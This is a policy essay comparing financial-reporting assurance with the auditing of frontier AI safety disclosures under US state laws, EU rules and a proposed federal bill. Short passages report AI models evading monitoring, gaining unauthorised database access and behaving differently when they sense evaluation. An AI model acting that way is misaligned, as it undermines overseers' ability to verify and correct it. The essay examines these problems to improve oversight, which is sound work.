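# Financial reporting assurance as a model for verifying AI safety disclosures

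## How company accounts are checked and what AI developers must disclose

Financial reporting assurance is the system that lets people outside a company rely on the figures the company publishes about itself. The company writes its own accounts, and others, chiefly an independent auditor, check them against rules the company did not write. The US system took its present form with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which Congress passed after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

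Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now publish safety disclosures. These cover a model's dangerous capabilities (helping someone make a biological weapon, for instance), the safeguards around them, incidents, and the developer's own safety practices. California and the European Union already require many of these disclosures, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency has seriously considered whether they could be checked the way auditors check company accounts. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes the accounting system as "an obvious referent" for AI.

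### One revenue figure, from sale to investor

Suppose a software company sells a one-year subscription for $1.2 million. The service starts on October 1, the customer pays at once, and the company's financial year ends on December 31. Under US accounting standards, the company earned $300,000 in revenue this year, because it has delivered three of the twelve months it owes. It records the other $900,000 as a liability on its balance sheet until it delivers the rest.

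Those standards come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, recognises them as "generally accepted". Any two competent accountants should reach the same number for this contract, though harder contracts leave room for judgement.

The company then needs internal controls, which are procedures that prevent or catch errors. Someone other than the salesperson compares the invoice with the signed contract. The billing software records $100,000 as revenue each month, and at the end of the month an accountant checks that the liability has fallen by the same amount. When the annual report is ready, the chief executive and the chief financial officer sign a certification of the report and the controls behind it.

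An auditor, which is an accounting firm independent of the company, then checks the accounts. Its staff pick a sample of contracts, perhaps including this one. They read the signed copy, ask the customer to confirm the terms, find the payment on the bank statement and redo the arithmetic. They also look for side agreements, since a private letter letting the customer cancel in January could change the correct accounting. The firm then gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole present the company's finances fairly "in all material respects". An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable reader. Booking the extra $900,000 would be material for a company with a yearly profit of $2 million, but almost certainly not for one that earns $20 billion.

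The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under SEC oversight, checks the auditor. It registers audit firms, sets the standards for their work, inspects them and can punish them. Its inspectors might review this audit and assess whether the staff did enough to establish when the service began. The SEC can also take the company, its officers or the auditor to court. The investor sees none of this work, and the $300,000 appears only as part of total revenue.

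Auditors call a specific, testable claim by the company an assertion. In recording even one line of revenue, the company claims that the sale took place, that the amount is right, and that it belongs to this year. In reporting the total, it also claims that nothing is missing. To check that recorded sales took place, the auditor starts from the ledger and works back to the contracts. To check that nothing was left out, the auditor has to start from the contracts and work forward, because an omitted sale leaves no entry in the ledger to follow.

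An attestation is an independent practitioner's written conclusion on whether someone else's assertion meets stated criteria, which for company accounts are the accounting standards. American practice mostly keeps the word for subjects other than the accounts themselves, such as a company's controls, but the reasoning is the same. Management makes a claim first, and the auditor responds to it. NTIA likewise describes financial audits as reviews of management's certified claims about its controls and figures.

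An auditor can also offer more or less confidence. The opinion on the annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The following spring, the company will recognise another $300,000 from the same contract in its quarterly accounts, for which the auditor gives only limited assurance. The auditor does much less work on these accounts, mainly asking management questions and comparing the figures with earlier periods, and reports only that nothing came to its attention that would call for a material change.

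### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Most of these links existed before 2002, but they failed at Enron, a Houston energy company that used partnerships kept off its balance sheet to hide debt and inflate profit. In November 2001 Enron issued a restatement, a formal correction of published accounts, going back to 1997, and within weeks it was bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and about $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC's inquiry began, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had lost its clients.

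WorldCom, a telephone company and another Andersen client, used a much simpler method. It paid other carriers to use their lines, which is an ordinary running cost, but recorded billions of dollars of those payments as investments. This lowered its reported costs and raised its reported profits. Its internal auditors found the entries, and in June 2002 WorldCom disclosed $3.8 billion of them, a figure that later grew to around $11 billion. President Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley at the end of July.

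Four parts of the act matter for the comparison with AI:

- Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report, and to state that they have evaluated the company's controls.
- Section 404 requires management to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies the auditor must also attest to that control.
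- Section 906 adds a certification with criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison for an officer who wilfully signs a false one.
- Title I created the PCAOB and so ended the profession's oversight of itself.

NTIA judged the system of standards "relatively effective", while acknowledging its critics. Some of the most favorable testimony it received came from PwC, which recommended financial reporting to policymakers as "the gold standard". That testimony deserves less weight because PwC is one of the four big firms that sell audits.

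### What AI developers must disclose, to whom and from when

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and its duties began on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as the first state law to add a yearly independent audit.

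The three states share their main definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that makes such models and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Levi and colleagues' summary of the New York law gives a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but neither figure appears in the amended text from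 the New York State Senate (2026).

The European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice turns these obligations into procedures, and signing it is the easy way to show compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show some other way that it meets its duties under the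 Act.

The EU rules also apply more widely, at least on paper. They presume systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold could include hundreds of models within a few years.

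The resulting disclosures fall into four groups.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (under the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, since January 1, 2026 | Public, from January 1, 2027 | Public, from January 1, 2028 | To the Commission's AI Office, unredacted |
| Report on a new model | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | Public, by the day of release | To the AI Office, before release |
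| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, to the Emergency Management Agency | No separate document |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

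A frontier AI framework is the developer's document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted statute, lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer, not the state, sets these thresholds, but it must publish the framework and is legally required to comply with it. It must also review the framework yearly and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.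 It is too early to know whether that difference will matter.

The EU framework must contain more. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must state and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They must send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. At least every 12 months, they must also assess for themselves whether the framework is adequate and, separately, whether they have followed it.

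Developers publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed model. Some of the content required by the American laws is trivial, such as the developer's website, the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Because the laws require only summaries, the developer decides how much of an assessment to make public. The EU equivalent, the Model Report, goes to the regulator and covers how the provider identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks, according to the law firm BCLP.

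The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is unclear. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a 2028 start for frameworks but no separate date for transparency reports or three-monthly summaries, which suggests that both begin when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments under a framework that the state does not yet require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) interprets the act as requiring transparency reports from 2028, along with frameworks. The difference may matter little to a developer that already complies in California.

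Risk summaries cover models that the developer uses internally, sometimes well before release. The public never sees these summaries because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. California lets the developer switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while New York's office has to agree to the change.

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, and all three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment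 report on putting SB 53 into practice, that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. On a plain reading, a developer would not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt, the damage was modest and the model had not deceived the developer.

### Why the comparison is worth making

Readers of either kind of report rely on a document written by the party with the most to gain if it looks good. A company that books the whole $1.2 million in October looks like a better investment. An AI developer that finds its new model safely below a dangerous threshold can release it sooner and with cheaper safeguards. Each also holds nearly all the evidence and has legitimate reasons not to publish it. Customer contracts are commercial secrets, and a full record of how far a model got in helping to design a pathogen would be dangerous. The American AI laws therefore let developers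 redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years.

More publication therefore solves only part of the problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor would want to know whether anything is missing. A reader who has only the transparency report can ask about the tests it mentions, but to find a test that the developer ran and left out, someone has to start with the developer's own records and check that each test appears in the report.

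In financial reporting, an auditor reads a company's confidential contracts and publishes only a conclusion. California has nobody in the same position for AI developers. Ziosi presents SB 53 as having companies disclose and government bodies verify, but the act gives those bodies few means of verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The act gives neither of them a right to inspect the underlying test results.

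## Choosing criteria against which a safety claim can be checked

Even if California gave an auditor the right to read every test result a developer holds, the auditor would still need something to compare those results with. Accounting standards include a rule for calculating the year's revenue from the $1.2 million subscription, which comes to $300,000, but there is no such rule for deciding whether a developer is right to call a model safe.

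Financial audit works partly because accounting has agreed standards, but accounts are also checkable for reasons that have little to do with standards. Not all safety audits have to wait for AI to have agreed standards, because some safety claims would already pass the test that auditors apply to criteria. The claims that fail this test tend to be the ones readers care about most.

### The test for suitable criteria

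Accountants sometimes check things that no accounting standard covers, such as the floor area of a building or a company's compliance with a law. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard, an accountant may take on such work only if suitable criteria exist and the report's readers have access to them. Suitable criteria have four attributes:

- Relevance: they bear on the subject.
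- Objectivity: they are free from bias.
- Measurability: they permit reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that would change the conclusion.

The measurability requirement rules out the most safety claims. The accountant asks whether competent people using the same criteria would ordinarily get materially similar results, and should decline the work if the criteria are too vague for that. The PCAOB applies the same test to limited assurance, which offers less confidence, so a developer cannot get a vague safety claim assured by buying a cheaper opinion.

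Criteria that expert groups write and put out for public comment ordinarily count as suitable. A company may also write its own, in which case the accountant has to judge them against the four attributes. Two companies can choose different criteria for the same subject. In the PCAOB's example, one company might define customer satisfaction as resolving every complaint and another as repeat purchases within three months. Both are measurable, but a company whose customers are unhappy and still keep buying would have reason to choose the second. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, points out that criteria designed for a regulator may not suit a wider group of readers.

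Measurable criteria can also leave out what matters. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Fear of lawsuits also encourages narrow criteria. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* reports one commenter's view that AI audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance. An auditor who follows that advice may report a precise result that doesn't address readers' questions.

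### What else makes accounts checkable

Financial accounts use money as a common unit, so a company can combine subscriptions, salaries and rent into one profit figure, and an auditor can compare errors in different items. Safety results have no common unit. They are reported as percentages of questions answered, hours of expert time saved or numbers of blocked requests, which cannot be added together.

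Double-entry bookkeeping also helps. When the customer pays $1.2 million, the software company's bookkeeper records the payment twice, as a $1.2 million increase in cash and an equal increase in the liability to the customer. Assets must equal liabilities plus the owners' equity, so an entry made on only one side shows up quickly. Someone who invents a sale must also invent an asset, such as cash or a customer's debt, which the auditor can look for. The method does not catch everything. WorldCom's books could still balance because it recorded real payments under the wrong heading.

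An AI developer can delete an unwelcome test result without upsetting any such balance. The nearest substitute is probably the record of computing use. Running an evaluation takes processor time, which the developer's systems log and somebody pays for, so an auditor could compare those logs with the list of evaluations in the report. This would be slow, and small tests might not be noticeable in the logs.

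Auditors also get evidence from outsiders. A bank confirms the company's balance directly to the auditor, and a customer confirms its contract. Neither usually gains by helping the company lie. Most evidence about a model is on the developer's machines, though outside evaluators and cloud providers may hold some. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late. That seems right to me as a description of accounting practice, and it matters more where no outsider comparable to a bank can supply the missing evidence.

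### Four kinds of safety claim

Claims of fact are the easiest to check. If a developer says it ran a biological-weapons evaluation on a model before release, and names the evaluation, the model version and the date, any two competent auditors should agree on whether the claim is true. It is harder to check that the report leaves nothing out, just as it is harder for financial auditors to find unrecorded sales than to verify recorded ones.

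For a process claim, such as "we followed our framework", the criterion is the framework. The developer has published it, so readers can see it, but whether it is measurable depends on the wording. An auditor can check a promise to test every new model for biological risk before release, but a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards to "severe" risks is too vague to check. Under the PCAOB's test, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion on the vague promise. If auditors gave conclusions on such promises, developers would have a reason to write vaguely, because vague promises are hard to break.

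Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares checking compliance to glancing at a student's essay to see whether it is complete and on topic, which is far less work than judging its arguments. The comparison holds for a well-written framework. It also shows the limit of a compliance audit, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework perfectly.

Agreed standards would help most with claims that report measurements, which can be checked only if the method is specified. For example, a developer might claim that a model answered 62% of the questions on a virology test correctly. That score depends on the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and whether its safeguards were on. The criterion therefore has to include both the test and a written protocol, so that an auditor can rerun it. Developers and assessors do not yet share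 such protocols. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards for capability evaluations can make study designs inconsistent.

Judgements such as "catastrophic risk from this model is low" fail the measurability requirement, because two experts could read the same evidence and give estimates that differ a hundredfold. Replacing "low" with "below 1 in 100,000 a year" makes the claim more precise, but helps the auditor only if there is also a reliable way to estimate the probability. An auditor can instead check how the developer reached its judgement: who made it, what evidence they had, and whether they followed the stated procedure. An outside expert can still offer a view on the risk itself, but the report should make clear that this is an expert's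 opinion, because the PCAOB does not want readers to confuse other professional reports with attestation.

### A weapons claim in testable parts

Suppose a developer states in a transparency report that its new model "gives no meaningful help to weapon makers". Before anyone can test this claim, the developer has to specify who the weapon makers are, what they are trying to do, what help they would have without the model, and how much extra help is meaningful.

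A developer might choose the following test. Biology graduates with no laboratory training spend two days writing a plan to produce a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen. Twenty use the model with its safeguards off, and 20 have only an internet search engine. Experts mark each plan out of 100. The developer treats the model's help as meaningful if the model group's average is more than 10 points higher. In this invented trial, the averages are 31 and 27, so the model passes because the 4-point difference is 6 points below the threshold.

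The developer is now making at least five assertions that an auditor could test.

| Assertion | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|
| The trial took place as described | Match participants' consent forms and payments with the session logs |
| The developer tested the model it released | Compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights |
| The report omits no similar trial | Start from computing logs and ethics approvals, and trace each trial to the report |
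| The scores are right | Have other biologists re-mark plans without knowing which group wrote them |
| The 10-point limit came before the results | Check the dated versions of the framework |

The auditor does not need to be a biologist to do this. The PCAOB lets accountants use specialists, provided the accountants know enough to set the specialist's task and evaluate the work.

The criterion still doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the average gap or to the top of the plausible range. With only 20 people in each group, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about −6 to 14 points. The model passes if the limit applies to the average and fails if it applies to the top of that range. A developer that doesn't specify which until the results are in can choose the one that lets the model pass.

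Even a perfect audit of all five assertions leaves several questions open. A plan on paper may not predict success in a laboratory. Results from untrained graduates tell us little about what a well-funded group with its own scientists could do, and a cleverer user might get more out of the model in two weeks than these participants did in two days. Ten points might also be the wrong limit if those points cover the one step that usually stops an attacker.

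Financial audits also leave a judgement to the reader. The auditor who confirms the $300,000 figure does not tell anyone whether to buy the shares. Investors decide that themselves, with help from prices, competitors' accounts and analysts. But most readers of a safety report want to be told whether the system is safe, which the auditor does not say, and few of them could work it out from the trial results.

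### How large an error matters

Companies and auditors often start from a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% of profit is immaterial. For a company with a yearly profit of $2 million, the threshold is $100,000, or one month of the subscription.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%, and whose managers and auditor therefore want to leave them alone. The SEC's staff accepted 5% as a first step but rejected it as a substitute for asking what a reasonable reader would consider important. The bulletin lists nine considerations that can make a small error material, including whether it:

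- turns a loss into a profit
- hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts
- affects compliance with regulations or loan terms
- increases managers' pay
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

Intent matters too. Managers who deliberately adjust profit by 3% presumably expect investors to care about the 3%.

In practice companies apply the rule loosely. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied companies' replies to 108 SEC letters about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In half of the replies, the error was at least 23.7% of profit in some period, yet managers deemed most of the errors immaterial. Unusually low profits explain about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5% of profit. The SEC challenged only about 16% of the managers' explanations. These companies are not typical, because the SEC tends to ask about doubtful cases, but the study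 suggests that an agreed definition leaves managers considerable discretion. Experts who reviewed the bulletin on its 25th anniversary saw no need to change it, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024).

A safety report has no figure like profit from which to calculate a 5% threshold for mistakes. The state laws define catastrophic risk using figures such as $1 billion in damage, but those describe the size of a disaster rather than the size of a mistake in a report. Estimating the expected damage from a mistake would require a reliable probability of disaster, which nobody has.

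The reasonable-reader definition transfers to AI safety reports better than the percentage does. People use these reports to judge a developer's decisions about whether to release a model, which safeguards to apply, and whether to tell a regulator. An error could count as material if correcting it would change one of those decisions under the developer's own framework. In the weapons trial, where the limit is a gap of 10 points, reporting 9.5 when the true gap is 10.5 would be material because the correction puts the model over the limit. Reporting 4 when the true gap is 6 would be a much larger error in percentage terms but not a material one, since the model is under the limit either way.

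Several of the SEC's qualitative considerations also apply to AI safety disclosures. An auditor could ask whether an error hides a jump in capability since the previous model, conceals an incident, or lets staff meet a launch date that their bonuses depend on. The auditor should also be suspicious of any deliberate error, even a small one.

The SEC's staff want auditors to weigh errors both individually and in total. An auditor can add up ten small revenue errors, but can't add up an understated hacking score, a late incident report and a missing safeguard test in a safety disclosure. The auditor can at least check whether these errors all make the model look safer, which would suggest bias.

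### "Benefits outweigh risk" as a criterion

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most direct attempt to supply a criterion for the judgement itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, and it went to two House committees. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require two kinds of check. Large frontier developers would need a yearly audit of whether they had "substantially complied" with their own frameworks. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an adequacy assessment from an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic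 risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this definition the benchmark for IVO assessments.

The definition is relevant but a poor measure. Imagine two assessors who have read the same test results and agree that a model's benefits are worth $20 billion a year and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. One puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, and passes the model. The other puts it at 1 in 100, which makes the expected loss $100 billion, and fails it.

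They would probably disagree about the benefits too. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or whether to subtract the benefits people could have had from a rival's model. It also allows a more useful model to carry more risk, so the developer of a very profitable model could skip a cheap safeguard and still pass.

Besides the definition, the bill would require each IVO to submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. The Commerce Department would license the IVO only if every part of the plan was adequate, and would also set minimum requirements for assessments. The criteria used in practice would therefore come from these plans and rules, and some of them might well pass the PCAOB's test. Two IVOs could still use different criteria, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

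Supporters see the gap in the statute as a strength. King argues that technical criteria written into law would soon be outdated. The campaign group Fathom likewise prefers one public standard, with competing verifiers who are accountable for results. This is a good reason to keep the criteria out of the statute, but someone still has to write them down before an assessor can apply them consistently.

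*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release. IVOs would provide a second opinion at the largest companies, but the developer would still make the first decision to release, and a company below the "very large" threshold would face no adequacy assessment.

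### Accounts rest on estimates too

But financial accounts are full of judgement too. "Other than cash, most items are estimated," the accounting professor Dennis Beresford told Compliance Week. If auditors can check those estimates, perhaps they can check a developer's estimate of risk.

A bank with $10 billion in loans cannot know which borrowers will default, so it might estimate that it will lose 2% of the money and record a $200 million allowance. A more pessimistic unemployment forecast might raise the estimate to 3%, and the extra $100 million would cut a $150 million profit by two-thirds. This gives the bank a clear incentive to choose the more optimistic forecast.

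The PCAOB's *AS 2501* gives auditors three ways to test such a figure, alone or in combination. They can test how the bank produced it by checking whether the method fits the accounting standards, tracing the data to loan records, and comparing the assumptions with past defaults and outside forecasts. They can make their own estimate, such as a range of $190 million to $240 million, and see whether the bank's figure falls within it. Or they can compare the figure with events after year-end, such as which borrowers paid. They must also consider whether the bank's estimates, taken together, are biased in its favor.

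An auditor could do much the same with a developer's claim that the risk of misuse is below its limit. The method would be the developer's reasoning from test results to risk, and the data would be the test logs. The assumptions might include how skilled attackers are and how often the safeguards stop them. The auditor could commission separate tests, then look at misuse reports after release. BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, argues similarly in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the assurance framework exists but AI lacks the content to put in it.

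The reply is strong, but it makes accounting look a little better than it is. *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates* (Christensen, Glover and Wood, 2012) found that some audited estimates based on managers' own models and inputs, such as the value of assets that rarely trade, had uncertainty many times larger than the materiality threshold. The paper asked whether regulators now expect more assurance on such figures than auditors can give. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on management's number and give too little weight to evidence against it. An auditor of AI safety claims who starts from the developer's own risk estimate would face the same danger.

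### Where the comparison with estimates breaks down

A loan-loss estimate can eventually be compared with the actual loss, since both are amounts of money, but a safety evaluation usually measures something other than the harm people worry about. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure) and ecological validity (whether its results hold in real conditions). A multiple-choice virology test might fail on both counts, because a model may answer from memory and because growing a virus doesn't involve choosing from listed options. A bank's auditor can look up which methods are acceptable under accounting standards, but an AI auditor has no agreed list of tests that predict real harm, and a second test by the auditor may share the weaknesses of the first.

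Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not, which makes the problem harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve it.

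Unlike a loan record, an AI model may change when an auditor examines it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts that this is enough, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor can sample ordinary use to see how the model has behaved so far, and use tests to see how it responds to dangerous situations that have not yet come up.

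The last difficulty is the lack of a track record. A bank can compare its 2% with decades of defaults. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe on the scale the state laws describe, so an auditor has little to calibrate against. If 100 comparable models had been released without a catastrophe, an auditor could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3% per model. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases. Newer models are also more capable than older ones, so even the 3% figure would be too low for them.

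Smaller incidents can fill part of the gap. A developer could predict how often users will get past its safeguards in the next six months, and an auditor could compare the prediction with the count. A developer that is repeatedly wrong about common failures deserves less trust on rare ones. But a good record on small incidents is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe, which may happen in a way that no smaller incident did.

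## Deciding who writes the disclosure standards

An auditor can check a developer's predicted number of small incidents against the actual number only if somebody has defined "incident". A developer that writes its own definition can leave out awkward cases, and nobody can compare the counts of two developers that use different definitions. American companies had much the same freedom in their accounting until the 1930s.

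### The SEC and its private standard-setters

The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave the federal government power to decide how public companies prepare their accounts. The SEC has held that power since 1934 but has mostly let private bodies write the rules. In 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they used a method that lacked "substantial authoritative support". The accountants' professional institute enlarged its Committee on Accounting Procedure to supply that support.

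About 20 accountants served on the committee part-time. By 1959 they had issued 51 bulletins, most of which dealt with a single problem, and had often let companies choose between methods. The institute then replaced the committee with the Accounting Principles Board, whose members also served part-time and kept their jobs. Many worked at accounting firms, so they were voting on rules for their own clients.

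The new board lost much of its authority in a dispute over a tax credit. In 1962 Congress began giving companies a credit for buying equipment. A company with a $1 million credit on a machine that would last ten years could add the full amount to its profit at once or add $100,000 a year. The board required the second method. Several of the largest accounting firms refused to enforce the rule, the SEC accepted both methods, and in 1964 the board allowed both too. When it tried again to require the second method in 1971, Congress passed a law that let companies choose.

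FASB took over in 1973. A separate foundation appoints its seven members, who work full-time and have to leave their previous employers. The SEC has treated FASB's standards as authoritative ever since, according to NTIA, but has kept the power to write standards itself.

Section 108 of Sarbanes-Oxley put this arrangement into law. The SEC may recognise a body's standards as "generally accepted" if the body is private, decides by majority vote and has procedures for handling new issues promptly. Most of its trustees must have had no ties to an audit firm for at least two years. The body must also consider whether its standards are up to date and whether to bring them closer to international ones. The SEC confirmed in 2003 that FASB qualified.

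FASB used to rely partly on donations from accounting firms and companies, which could stop giving if they disliked a proposal. Section 109 of the act replaced the donations with a compulsory fee on public companies, in proportion to their market value, so a company must pay even if it opposes a standard.

### How FASB makes a standard

1. Investors, companies, auditors or regulators bring a problem to FASB.
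2. The staff research it, and the board decides whether to take it on.
3. The board debates the options in public meetings.
4. It publishes a draft with its reasons and invites written comments. It may also hold public round tables.
5. The staff analyse the comments, and the board goes through the disputed points again in public. If the changes are large, it may publish a second draft.
6. If at least four of the seven members vote in favor, FASB issues the standard, along with any dissents.
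7. Companies get time to prepare. For major standards, FASB later reviews how well they work.

FASB took 12 years to produce the current revenue standard, which gives the $300,000 figure for the software subscription. It began the project in 2002, published drafts in 2010 and 2011, and issued the standard in May 2014. Public companies started using it in 2018. FASB can settle narrow questions much faster, but an AI safety standard that took 12 years would be of little use when ChatGPT is only four years old.

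### The international boards

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) has worked from London since 2001. Its procedure resembles FASB's, but no regulator backs the IASB, so its standards bind companies only where a government adopts them. More than 140 jurisdictions now require them for most public companies, and the EU has done so since 2005. The IASB's parent foundation still relies partly on voluntary contributions.

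In November 2021 the same foundation announced a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board, to write standards for claims that mostly fall outside the accounts. This board is the closer parallel to AI safety. It published drafts in March 2022 and its first two standards in June 2023, only 19 months after the announcement. One covers sustainability risks in general and the other climate.

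The board was able to move quickly because it took over the standards of earlier bodies, built on recommendations that a financial task force had published in 2017, and adopted a method of counting greenhouse gases that companies had used for about two decades. Under the climate standard, a company reports its emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and explains how it measured them. The standard sets no limit on emissions, so readers judge the figures for themselves. An AI board could copy this procedure, but it would have no common unit and far fewer tested methods to adopt.

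### How standards change under political pressure

In the early 1990s, companies recorded executives' cash pay as a cost but usually recorded no cost for share options of the same value. In June 1993 FASB proposed to count the options as a cost. Technology companies campaigned against the change, and the largest accounting firms sided with them. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution opposing the proposal, and Senator Joseph Lieberman later introduced a bill that would have required SEC approval for every FASB standard.

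In December 1994, FASB dropped its plan to make companies record stock options as an expense. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to record the cost but let them disclose it in a footnote instead, and nearly all of them did. After Enron, FASB tried again, and in December 2004 it made the expense compulsory. The House had passed a bill to weaken the rule, but the Senate never passed it. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in 1994 and had urged FASB to back down, later said that doing so was probably his biggest mistake as chairman.

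In 2009 the pressure came from banks. Fair-value rules made them carry many assets at current market prices, and the prices of mortgage securities had collapsed. Banks argued that prices from panic sales were a poor guide to what the loans would eventually pay. On March 12, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules within weeks or Congress would act. FASB published proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comments and voted on April 2. The changes gave banks more room to use their own estimates in inactive markets. They also let banks keep part of the loss on some securities out of reported profit, which passed by only 3 votes to 2. The IASB had skipped public consultation entirely in October 2008, when it loosened a related rule under European pressure.

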